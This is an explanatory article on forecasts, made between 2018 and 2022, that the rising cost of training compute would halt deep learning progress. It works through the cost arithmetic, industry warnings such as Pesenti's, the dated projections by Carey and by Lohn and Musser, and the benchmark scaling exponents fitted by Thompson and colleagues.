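# Forecasts that computing costs would halt deep learning progress

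## The argument from rising compute costs and the terms it uses

Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers and industry figures argued that progress in deep learning would soon slow because nobody would be able to pay for it. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Its best results had come from using more and more computation ("compute"), and they argued that the cost was growing too fast to last. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made the best-known academic version of the argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, concluding that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". Jerome Pesenti of Facebook had said much the same to the press some months earlier.

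AI forecasters had reason to care about compute growth because, if extra compute had been producing the progress, the date at which compute stops growing is also a rough forecast of when progress slows. Carey (2018), in a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out that experiments growing at the rate then observed would quickly become unaffordable. As a milestone for how far the trend might get before it stopped, Carey proposed a project with as much compute as it takes to run a human brain for 18 years. Such a project might match an 18-year-old's abilities if its algorithms were as good as the brain's. A reply titled *On AI and Compute* accepts that the trend will soon end but raises the possibility that AI systems will have passed the brain's compute by then, in which case the end of the trend would matter a good deal less.

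### From operations to dollars

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training consists of feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, over and over. All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that training uses. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a different quantity, the speed of a chip. The two are easy to mix up.)

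Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, says in its methods guide *Estimation* that training compute for most language models is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter each time the network processes an example. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes four.

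Turning operations into money takes two more steps. Divide the operations by the speed of the chip to get machine time, then multiply by the price of machine time:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation) × price per unit of time

The calculation includes utilisation because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent.

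OpenAI trained the image model iGPT-L in 2020 with about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP on Nvidia V100 chips. A V100 is rated at 125 trillion operations per second and delivers 37.5 trillion at 30 percent utilisation, so the training run would take one chip 2,500 days, or 60,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $120,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, 38 times as much, so it costs about $4.6 million on the same assumptions. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an outside estimate of the same amount for GPT-3. The exact match is luck, since a different but equally reasonable price or utilisation would change the answer by a factor of two, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

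The price per chip-hour also depends on who owns the chip. The 2024 AI Index based its cost estimates on cloud rental prices, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). A company that owns its chips can instead calculate the amortised training cost, which is a share of the chips' purchase price plus the cost of energy for the run. This can be far below the price of the hardware, because the same chips are later used for other work.

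Then there is the matter of which computation to count. Most published figures, including those of Sevilla and colleagues, cover only the final training run, the one that produced the finished model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and repeated trials of different settings, and R&D compute is the name for the whole of it. The difference can be large. Google's T5-11B, a language model of 2019, took about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which at the assumed $2 rate comes to roughly half a million dollars. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 million for the T5 project as a whole. (Google used its own chips, so the comparison is crude.)

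Inference, which means running the finished model to get answers from it, is a separate cost. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but a popular product gives many answers. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that most neural-network compute was already used for inference. It saw this as a reason for optimism, because a company with many chips for serving customers can use some of them for training.

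### Power laws

The argument needs a claim about how much compute an improvement takes, and the usual form of that claim is a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. On axes where each step is a multiplication by ten, the relation is a straight line. Thompson and colleagues wrote it as

compute ∝ performance^k

where performance is one divided by the error rate and k is the scaling exponent. Halving the error doubles performance, so it multiplies compute by 2 to the power k. With k = 1 that is a doubling. With k = 4 it is 16 times. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, Thompson and colleagues estimated k at about 9, and 2⁹ is 512.

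At k = 9, halving the error takes 512 times the compute, or nine doublings. Halving it again takes another nine doublings, for a total of about 260,000 times the starting amount. Even cutting the error by a tenth, say from 10 percent to 9, takes about 2.6 times the compute. How quickly the error falls over time therefore depends on how long compute takes to double.

### The 2018 measurement of compute growth

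Most of the early warnings extrapolated a figure from OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold each year. (The post first gave 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip density, had a doubling time of about two years. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

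Amodei and Hernandez chose 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail for an estimate. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Where they could, they counted the operations in the network directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by rated speed, training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five and a half days, the chip-based method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the direct count gives 0.0054. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a total change of 300,000-fold.

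The choice of systems is a bigger issue than the arithmetic. The sample deliberately tracks systems that used a lot of compute, and the post also lists important results that needed little. One is the Transformer, the network design behind later language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in 2017, less than the ResNet image network of 2015. The tenfold rate described the experiments that used the most compute, and a good idea could still be demonstrated with far less.

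The source of the growth in compute mattered as much to the cost argument as its speed. Better chips had contributed, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Thompson and colleagues built on this point. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, while NoisyStudent, a leading image model of 2019, used about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days. Costs can stay flat when compute grows because chips improve, but they rise nearly as fast as compute when the growth comes from running more chips for longer.

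Amodei and Hernandez did not themselves predict a halt. They wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but they pointed out that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and warned against assuming with confidence that growth would stop in the short term.

Later datasets gave a growth rate less than half of OpenAI's estimate. Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, or a bit over fourfold growth a year. When they restricted the data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time was 3.7 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2. So OpenAI's estimate was about right for its period, but growth in that period was unusually fast. Sevilla and colleagues preferred a somewhat different explanation, in which a few companies began training a separate class of very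 large models around 2015, and OpenAI fitted a single trend line to both classes. In that case, compute for the large models doubled only about every ten months, though this estimate is imprecise because it is based on 16 models.

Estimates of compute growth depend heavily on the AlphaGo systems. In 2018 they were at the end of the trend line and made growth look fast. By 2020 they made it look slow. Sevilla and colleagues report that another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, argued growth had stalled because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as untypical, since most of their compute went into simulating games. Without them, growth among the ten largest models of the day slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018; with them the figure is 3.3. A later Epoch AI dataset lists AlphaGo Zero at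 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute and far below 300,000 times. Early growth is still rapid in that dataset. Google's translation system of September 2016 used 14,000 times the compute AlexNet had used four years earlier, which implies a doubling every three and a half months, though any two endpoints are weak evidence of a trend.

Epoch AI's regression over all 428 notable models since 2010 shows training compute growing 4.7-fold a year, and its estimate for frontier language models since 2020 is about fivefold a year. Four- to fivefold is therefore a better summary of the long run than tenfold. If a run costs $1 million and the price of an operation never falls, the equivalent run five years later costs $100 billion at tenfold annual growth and $1.6 billion at 4.4-fold. The lower rate doesn't change the direction of the argument, but it delays the predicted limit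 by years.

### The argument in five premises

The warnings differ in wording and emphasis, and few of them spell out every step. Put together, the full argument runs:

1. Better performance needs steeply more compute.
2. Compute will not get cheaper fast enough to offset this.
3. Better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute, will not close the gap.
4. Spending cannot rise much further.
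5. The gains are not worth the price.

Therefore progress slows.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that spending has to keep growing steeply. The required growth in spending is the growth in compute that the curve requires, divided by the product of the gain in compute per dollar and the gain from better methods. Premises 4 and 5 are separate reasons why spending won't keep growing steeply, and either would be enough.

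A steep curve does not by itself determine how much spending must rise. Suppose, hypothetically, that the error is to halve over six years and the exponent is 9, so that halving it takes 512 times the compute. If neither hardware nor methods improve, spending must rise 512-fold. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it rises eightfold over the period, and spending must rise only 64-fold. If methods improve at the same pace as well, spending must rise eightfold. If spending stops growing altogether, progress slows but does not stop. With hardware gains alone, the nine doublings needed to halve the error would take 18 years, compared with about two and a half years at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling rate.

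Thompson and colleagues mostly defend a weaker version of the argument. They describe what follows if progress continues "along current lines", and they expect cost to push researchers toward more efficient methods. In this version, premise 3 is a condition rather than a prediction, and continued progress through better methods would support the argument. The stronger version, that progress would in fact slow, requires premise 3 to be true.

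### Three meanings of "unsustainable"

The word "unsustainable" did a lot of work in these warnings, and it covers three claims that need different evidence.

One is that nobody can pay. This is premise 4, a claim about budgets and capital markets. It is also about whether there are enough chips to buy, which is roughly what "technically" unsustainable adds. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate a spending limit with OpenAI, which had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft. If that had been its entire budget, no training run could have cost more.

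Another claim, premise 5, is that a training run is not worth paying for. A company may have the money for a run and decline to spend it because a slightly lower error rate would earn too little. Investors can also pay for things that turn out not to be worth it. A long record of ever larger training runs would therefore refute the claim that nobody can pay, but it would not show whether the runs were worth the money.

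The remaining claim, that the environmental harm from computing is unacceptable, mainly because of electricity use and carbon emissions, matches none of the five premises. Most of the harm falls on people other than the developer, so a developer can afford the computing and profit from it despite the damage. Environmental harm would slow progress only if governments, customers or the companies themselves acted on it.

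## Industry warnings and early forecasts that spending was near its limit

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, gave the best-known industry warning about compute costs twice in 2019, first in July at VentureBeat's Transform conference. He said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). He cited OpenAI's finding of tenfold yearly growth and said keeping up that pace was "just not possible." He expected researchers to keep using more compute and gaining from it, but more slowly.

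Pesenti was blunter in an interview with Wired, which Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) covered on 5 December. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* quotes the passage at length. Pesenti said that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year and might now be in seven figures. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures, because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that". He expected the field to hit a wall at some point, and said that in many ways it already had. He advised weighing costs against benefits and getting the most out of the available compute.

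Seven figures means anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At tenfold a year, a seven-figure experiment in 2019 becomes an eight-figure one in 2020, a nine-figure one in 2021 and a ten-figure one in 2022. So Pesenti was describing a limit that the trend would reach in about two years. (He seems to have turned OpenAI's figure for compute into a figure for cost, but over so short a period the difference delays the dates by less than a year.)

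His claim that tenfold annual growth could not last is close to certain, since at that rate costs would go from millions to trillions of dollars in six years. His claim that nobody could afford nine or ten figures is weaker. It puts a ceiling on budgets somewhere below $100 million, and that ceiling doesn't follow from the first claim. If costs grew threefold a year instead of tenfold, a $1 million experiment would still pass $100 million in a little over four years.

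Events could quickly refute the claim that spending was near its ceiling. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) reports that OpenAI claims to have spent $100 million on GPT-4, its 2023 language model. That figure is the developer's own and is the smallest possible nine-figure sum, but it is enough to refute the claim that nobody could afford to spend nine figures.

### Pesenti's later remarks

In *Facebook as an AI company*, around mid-2020, Turck asked Pesenti about hardware costs. Pesenti said his "wall" remark had been "just stating the obvious", because exponential growth always stops somewhere and tenfold growth a year would too. He was still pushing his own team to find the next advance from scaling up. This general point is easier to defend than a specific limit, but Pesenti also suggested a limit in the same conversation. When Turck raised the possibility of a single training run costing millions,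 Pesenti said runs on that scale were not sustainable, even for companies like Facebook. GPT-3 cost about that much. If anything, his ceiling in 2020 was lower than the one he had given Wired.

By December 2022, Pesenti had left Meta (formerly Facebook) and was much more impressed by scaling. In Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*, an interview for a machine-learning podcast, he said that scale was "working amazingly well" and that a year earlier he would not have guessed how far the field would get. Just before he left, Meta had switched on one of the largest AI computing clusters in the world. He would not give the price, but called it "staggeringly expensive". He worried that so few organisations could train at that scale, but could not see how to avoid this, given how well it worked.

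The cluster doesn't by itself refute what Pesenti said in 2019, because a company spreads the price of a cluster over many experiments, but it does show that Facebook was still willing to spend. Pesenti himself gave a reason, saying that larger recommendation systems, especially for advertising, had paid for his whole team of a few thousand people several times over. He also still believed, as he had in 2019, that the field was wasteful and had plenty of room to optimise.

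### Other warnings of 2019 and 2020, and the replies

Naveen Rao, who headed Intel's AI Products Group, warned of hardware limits at Intel's AI Summit on 12 November 2019. According to BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel's Rao Says* (2019), he said that the number of parameters in the biggest networks was growing about tenfold a year, and that current hardware could handle at most ten billion. Intel's largest customers were running into hardware constraints. Once a network occupied several racks of servers, the bottleneck was how fast data could move between them. This is the "technical" sense of unsustainable, since a buyer with unlimited money would have had the same problem.

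Rao also had chips to sell. Intel's press release for the event quotes him as saying that the industry was reaching a "breaking point" in computing hardware and memory, and that purpose-built chips such as Intel's new ones were necessary for progress to continue (Intel, 2019). ServeTheHome (2019), a hardware news site, reported from the same event that Intel saw "a long runway" for tenfold growth in model complexity. The two accounts are compatible, because a chip company benefits if its customers believe that the trend will continue and that their present hardware can't keep up with it.

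Rao had said that a network of ten billion parameters would be followed by one of a hundred billion. OpenAI passed that mark in 2020 with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Growth in parameter counts later stalled. Lohn notes that the largest publicly known single network at the end of 2023 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion. He attributes the stall largely to Google's work on its Chinchilla model, which showed that a smaller network trained on more data could do better than a larger one. Developers could therefore keep adding compute without adding parameters, so parameter count, Rao's measure of growth, stopped being a good guide to cost.

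*The Economist* published an article titled *The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* in its 13 June 2020 issue. Wladawsky-Berger (2020), who writes on technology and business, counted seven articles in that issue on the limits of AI. The overview article described AI as "running up against limits of one kind or another", and cost was one of them.

Some coverage went further than the people it quoted. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* reported, based on Pesenti's remarks on cost, that AI in its current form was reaching its maximum capacity, at least for the time being. However, Pesenti had told Wired that not every area had reached the limit of scaling.

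The direct replies were mostly weak. Analytics India Magazine's *Facebook's AI Head Is Wrong. No, We Will NOT Hit The Wall* argued that researchers always find a way around obstacles, and pointed to new AI chips, cloud services, open-source collaboration and Google's quantum computing results. It did not estimate how much any of these would save, and it conceded that rising costs would hurt AI development. Its most useful point, made in passing, was that healthcare and space technology had also faced rising research costs and had looked for ways to cope with them.

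The newsletter The Batch gave a better reply in the autumn of 2020. *Giant Models Bankrupt Research* put the cost of beating the top image benchmarks at millions of dollars, but attributed the rising cost to the race for first place. The cost of training a model to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet (93 percent, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses) had fallen from $2,523 in 2017 to $13 a year later. In July, ArnoldIT's *The Cost of Training Smart Software* (2020) had reported on an article claiming that the cost of training was improving at 50 times the speed of Moore's law. Pesenti, however, was talking about the cost of improving on existing performance, which could rise steeply even while the cost of matching it fell 194-fold.

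### Carey's forecast of 2018

None of these speakers gave a date for when the money would run out. Carey (2018) had already calculated one in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, using how fast the cost of the largest experiment was growing, what that experiment cost at the time, and the most that anyone could spend on one.

For the growth rate, Carey took OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months and subtracted the fall in the price of computation. That price had dropped tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but more recently only tenfold every 12 years. With these two rates as a range, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The footnotes contain a small slip. The formula needs the number of tenfold increases per year and uses the number of years per tenfold increase, 0.97, in its place. The corrected range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, and all of Carey's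 dates move forward by three to six months.)

Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices. Carey cut this to about $3 million, guessing that Google's internal costs were a tenth of what it charged customers. Adding preliminary experiments brings the total to between $3 million and $10 million.

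Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment, because Amazon and Google each spent around that much a year on research and development. Carey set the US government's limit at $200 billion, about 1 percent of GDP. The precedents were the Manhattan Project, at about 1 percent of GDP, and NASA during the Apollo programme, at about half a percent.

An increase from $10 million to $20 billion is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold steps. At 1.1 to 1.4 years per step, companies would reach their limit after 3.7 to 4.6 years, between the spring of 2022 and early 2023. The government would reach its limit after five to six years, between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Carey also considered a breakthrough in specialised hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, but this would extend the trend by only three or four years. Carey therefore concluded that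 the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and noted that growth could stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less economically useful.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this prediction bold because companies would have dropped out by then and the government would be within a year of its limit. Another AI Impacts post, *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, accepted Carey's view that the trend would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

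Tenfold growth did not last, as Carey had predicted and contrary to Brockman's forecast, but it slowed long before anyone came near Carey's spending limit. When Carey's forecast period for companies ended in early 2023, the $100 million that OpenAI claimed to have spent on GPT-4 was 0.5% of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could spend. The outcome therefore did not test Carey's assumption about budgets.

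### Lohn and Musser's forecast of 2022

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 in *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They borrowed OpenAI's title and its revised doubling time of 3.4 months. For prices they used Google's rental rate for its own AI chips, which works out at about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips run constantly at their advertised top speed. They chose this generous assumption to avoid overstating the problem. It puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.65 million, though they thought the usual estimate of $4.6 million was probably closer.

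Extending OpenAI's trend line to the end of 2021 gives a model that requires just over a million petaflop/s-days and costs more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser called this a large price but "not unobtainable", then calculated when the projected cost would pass that of some very large public projects.

| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
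| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend even as much on a single model as the search for the Higgs boson had cost. They concluded that the trend would have to break within two to three years at the latest, by about the start of 2025. Cheaper computation would barely change the projection. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the projected cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. Doubling every two years would move the date to May 2027.

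Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year and that each chip lasted about three years. They calculated that by December 2025, a model on the trend line would need all the AI chips in all data centres, running for three years without a break. If they had underestimated the supply tenfold, the date would be only a year later. They considered coordination arguably the most serious obstacle, because chips spend more time passing results to one another as more of them share the work. The largest networks no longer fit on one chip, and a single copy of Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model from 2021, was spread over 280 of them.

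The cost projection is weakest at its starting point of $450 million, the trend line's value for the end of 2021. No known model had cost close to that. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when the trend line was at 20,000. Nvidia's researchers had estimated that a trillion-parameter model, larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, would take 42,000, which Lohn and Musser priced at $19.2 million, about 4 percent of the trend line's figure. They noticed the gap and correctly read it as a sign that the slowdown might already have begun. But the gap also makes the dates in the table less reliable, because they assume that spending was still following the trend line. Developers had far more room to raise their spending than a comparison with US GDP suggests.

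Lohn and Musser disagreed with Pesenti about what was affordable. They guessed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and cost about $200 million. Their guess about size was far off, since Lohn estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 had no more than about 520 billion parameters, but their cost figure was within a factor of two of what OpenAI later claimed. They thought a national government could easily afford a still larger model costing over $2 billion.

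They wrote that AI progress "will not grind to a halt" if growth in compute slows, but will come to depend more on better algorithms and on models tailored to particular applications. They advised governments to spend money on training and attracting researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing power. That advice is weaker if spending on compute could keep rising quickly.

### Why the growth rate matters more than the ceiling

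When costs rise tenfold a year, a budget ten times larger lasts only one more year. This makes both forecasts look very robust to errors in the assumed limit. Carey could replace a company's budget with the US government's, and Lohn and Musser could be wrong about the chip supply by a factor of ten, and the dates would barely change.

An error in the assumed growth rate can move the predicted date by years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold, between 2009 and mid-2022. Starting from Carey's $10 million in 2018, costs growing at that rate would reach the company ceiling of $20 billion around the spring of 2025 and the government ceiling two years later. The study's estimates for the period beginning in 2015 or 2016 are only 0.2 orders of magnitude a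 year, or 1.6-fold, with a wide margin of error. At that rate, costs would not reach the company ceiling until about 2035.

Epoch AI's study used nearly the same ceiling as Carey, $233 billion, or about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. In the Alignment Forum version, the author describes lowering the projected growth rate partly because of Lohn and Musser's arguments. Their reasoning therefore still influenced later forecasts after forecasters had stopped using their 3.4-month doubling time.

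In December 2023, Lohn again found that compute growth in the largest training runs appeared to be slowing, and thought it unlikely that anyone could resume the trend of the 2010s. This time he gave more weight to diminishing returns than to cost. Using OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, he estimated that a $10 million model would solve about 64 percent of a set of programming problems and a $100 million model about 74 percent. Extending the curve to $1 trillion gave only about 91 percent. Developers who had adapted GPT-4 for programming had already reached 94.4 percent without training a larger model.

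## How the 2020 study fitted compute to benchmark error

The industry warnings and the early forecasts extended a trend over time. In July 2020, Neil Thompson and three colleagues instead measured how much more compute the better models on a benchmark had used than the worse ones. Thompson and Gabriel Manso worked at MIT, Kristjan Greenewald at a joint MIT-IBM laboratory, and Keeheon Lee at Yonsei University in Seoul. They first argued from theory that deep learning has to use a lot of compute, then fitted lines to published results on several benchmarks and extended those lines to error rates that nobody had reached.

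### Why theory gives an exponent of at least four

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, the best ImageNet model at the time, had 480 million parameters, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. In practice the extra parameters help, although classical statistics suggests that such a model will memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. The training procedure limits this. In their theoretical argument, Thompson and colleagues inferred that the number of parameters has to grow with the amount of data.

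The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples. If parameters grow in proportion to the number of examples, n, the cost grows as n².
2. The typical error of a statistical estimate (the root mean squared error) falls at best as 1/√n. Doubling performance, which means halving the error, therefore takes at least four times the data.
3. So n grows as performance squared, and compute, which grows as n², grows as performance to the fourth power.

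The authors called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and added that the true exponent "may be worse".

Step 2 is the weak point, because benchmarks such as ImageNet count wrong labels, while the theory is about errors in estimating a number. The paper notes that the two are related if each label is written as a row of zeros with a single one. But the share of wrong labels then corresponds to the squared error, which can fall as fast as 1/n. The same reasoning would then give an exponent of two instead of four, so four is best read as a rough guide to what might be possible.

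A simulation with much simpler models illustrates why flexible models need so much computing. Only ten of its 1,000 candidate variables affect the outcome. An "oracle" model contains those ten, and an "expert" model contains nine of them and one wrong one. A flexible model estimates the effect of all 1,000, and a regularised model does the same but with a penalty that pushes most of the estimates to zero. The regularised model is the most like a neural network.

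The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to match what the oracle achieved with 15, and the regularised model needed 175. The expert model did well with little data but stopped improving because it lacked one of the variables that mattered, and the regularised model overtook it once there was enough data. Regularisation reduced the data needed much more than the computation, because the computer still had to estimate 1,000 effects. Thompson and colleagues concluded that deep learning needs a lot of computation "by design", because it considers a vast number of possibilities, which is how it can find patterns that experts miss.

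### Collecting the data

To compare real models with the theory, the researchers searched the arXiv preprint server for papers on particular benchmarks and extracted the figures by hand. They ended up with 1,058 papers. Where a paper named its chips but not their speed, they used the manufacturer's rating for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Most papers gave too little information about computing to be useful. The study lists 609 models across nine benchmarks, counting a model once for each benchmark it appears under, but its authors could calculate the total computing capacity used in training for only 137. They could not calculate it for any of their 157 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller image tests, and they left both tests out of the analysis, along with speech recognition.

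The authors used two measures of compute because papers reported different things. The first is computation per network pass, the number of operations the network needs to process a single input. For some models, the authors had only the number of parameters and estimated the operations from that. The second is the hardware burden, which is the number of processors times their rated speed times the running time.

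Computation per pass doesn't depend on the hardware, but it leaves out how many images the network saw and how often, so two networks with the same figure can differ greatly in the total computation needed to train them. The hardware burden covers the whole training run, but it counts a chip as working at full speed even while it waits for data. Only ImageNet had enough papers for both measures, so the study had to rely on the hardware burden for the other benchmarks.

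### Two exponents for ImageNet

The ImageNet regression on computation per pass used 51 models:

log₁₀(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(computation per pass)

On this line, ten times the computation multiplies the error by 0.78, which would lower a 20 percent error rate to about 15.5 percent. The exponent is one divided by the slope, so a slope of 0.11 gives an exponent of about 9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 13.9. Differences in computation accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the error. The remaining 57 percent reflects all other differences between the models, such as their design and training.

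The estimate held up when the authors varied the analysis. Adding a time trend to account for improving methods left the slope at −0.11. Fitting the best results at each level of computation, instead of the average results, raised the exponent to 11.

The ImageNet regression on hardware burden used only 13 models and had a slope of −0.07, which implies an exponent of about 14. One plausible reason this is higher than the exponent of 9 for computation per pass is that developers of larger networks also trained them for longer or on more images, which computation per pass doesn't capture. But the published test statistics imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 50 for the hardware-burden exponent, so the data are also compatible with 9.

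The study's two exponents are easy to confuse. People usually quote 9, but the projected cost of $100 billion comes from the hardware-burden regression, whose exponent is about 14.

### The other benchmarks

These are the results for hardware burden on all five benchmarks, with "about 50" standing for the authors' own reading of a slope of −0.02:

| Benchmark | Task | Models | Slope | Exponent | Variance explained |
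|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Naming the object in a picture | 13 | −0.07 | about 14 | 45% |
| MS COCO | Locating several objects in a picture | 33 | −0.02 | about 50 | 29% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answering questions about a text | 16 | −0.13 | 7.7 | 68% |
| CoNLL 2003 | Finding names of people, places and organisations | 13 | −0.02 | about 50 | 42% |
| WMT 2014 | Translating English into French | 13 | −0.02 | about 50 | 52% |

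The authors also tried English-to-German translation, but the models varied too little in the computing power they used for a line to mean anything.

Rounding a slope this close to zero can change the exponent considerably. A slope reported as −0.02 could be anything from −0.015 to −0.025, which corresponds to exponents from 67 down to 40. The study's projections use the unrounded slopes and imply exponents of about 45 for MS COCO, 59 for CoNLL and 42 for translation.

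With an exponent of 50, reducing the error by a tenth takes about 200 times the compute, and halving it takes about 10¹⁵ times. If that relation were exact, adding compute would be a hopeless way to improve these systems. More likely, the models in the sample used very different amounts of compute but scored similarly for a mixture of reasons.

One reason may be how the study defines error, which for most of these tests is 100 minus the score. The translation score, BLEU, measures how much the wording of a machine translation overlaps with that of a human one. A correct translation that uses different words scores well below 100, so some "error" would remain no matter how good the system became. This flattens the slope and inflates the exponent.

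### From the exponent to $100 billion

The best ImageNet error rate in 2020 was 11.5 percent. Thompson and colleagues estimated that a model at that level required about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. (Their table shows 10¹⁴ because it uses gigaflops, or billions of operations.) They then asked what a 5 percent error rate would require.

Reducing the error from 11.5 to 5 percent multiplies performance by 11.5 ÷ 5 = 2.3. With an exponent of 14, compute rises by a factor of 2.3¹⁴, which is about 116,000, or roughly 10⁵. That brings the total to 10²⁸ FLOP and the cost to $100 billion.

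The 2020 study converted compute into dollars and carbon emissions using figures from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). It assumed 2020 hardware throughout, so both estimates rise in proportion to compute.

Because the exponent applies to a factor of 2.3, modest changes in it have large effects on the bill:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Increase in compute | Cost, starting from $1 million |
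|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The theoretical minimum | 28-fold | $28 million |
| 9 | ImageNet, computation per pass | 1,800-fold | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | ImageNet, hardware burden | 116,000-fold | about $100 billion |

The comparison slightly favors the exponent of 9, because it assumes a network needing more computation per pass would train on the same number of images. Even so, the choice between the study's two ImageNet estimates changes the cost by a factor of more than 60. In 2020, $1.8 billion would have been a very high cost for one model, but a large company could have afforded it. With an exponent of 8, the low end of the implied interval for the hardware-burden regression, the cost would be about $800 million.

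### Why the exponential projection is so much worse

A power law was not the only curve that fitted the data. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential relation and found that it matched about equally well, so they published both sets of projections. Converted from gigaflops to FLOP, they are:

| Benchmark | Error rate | Power law: compute | Power law: cost | Exponential: compute | Exponential: cost |
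|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% (2020 level) | 10²³ | $10⁶ | 10²³ | $10⁶ |
| | 5% | 10²⁸ | $10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | $10¹⁹ |
| | 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | 10¹²⁹ | $10¹¹² |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% (2020 level) | 10²² | $10⁵ | 10²² | $10⁵ |
| | 2% | 10²⁴ | $10⁷ | 10³² | $10¹⁵ |
| | 1% | 10²⁷ | $10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁹ | $10³² |
| MS COCO | 30% (from 46.7%) | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | 10³⁸ | $10²¹ |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2% (from 6.5%) | 10⁵² | $10³⁵ | 10⁹¹ | $10⁷⁴ |
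| WMT 2014 | 30% (from 54.4%) | 10³² | $10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ | $10²² |

On the exponential curve, reaching a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet would cost about 500,000 times the annual GDP of the United States, compared with the optimistic estimate of $100 billion.

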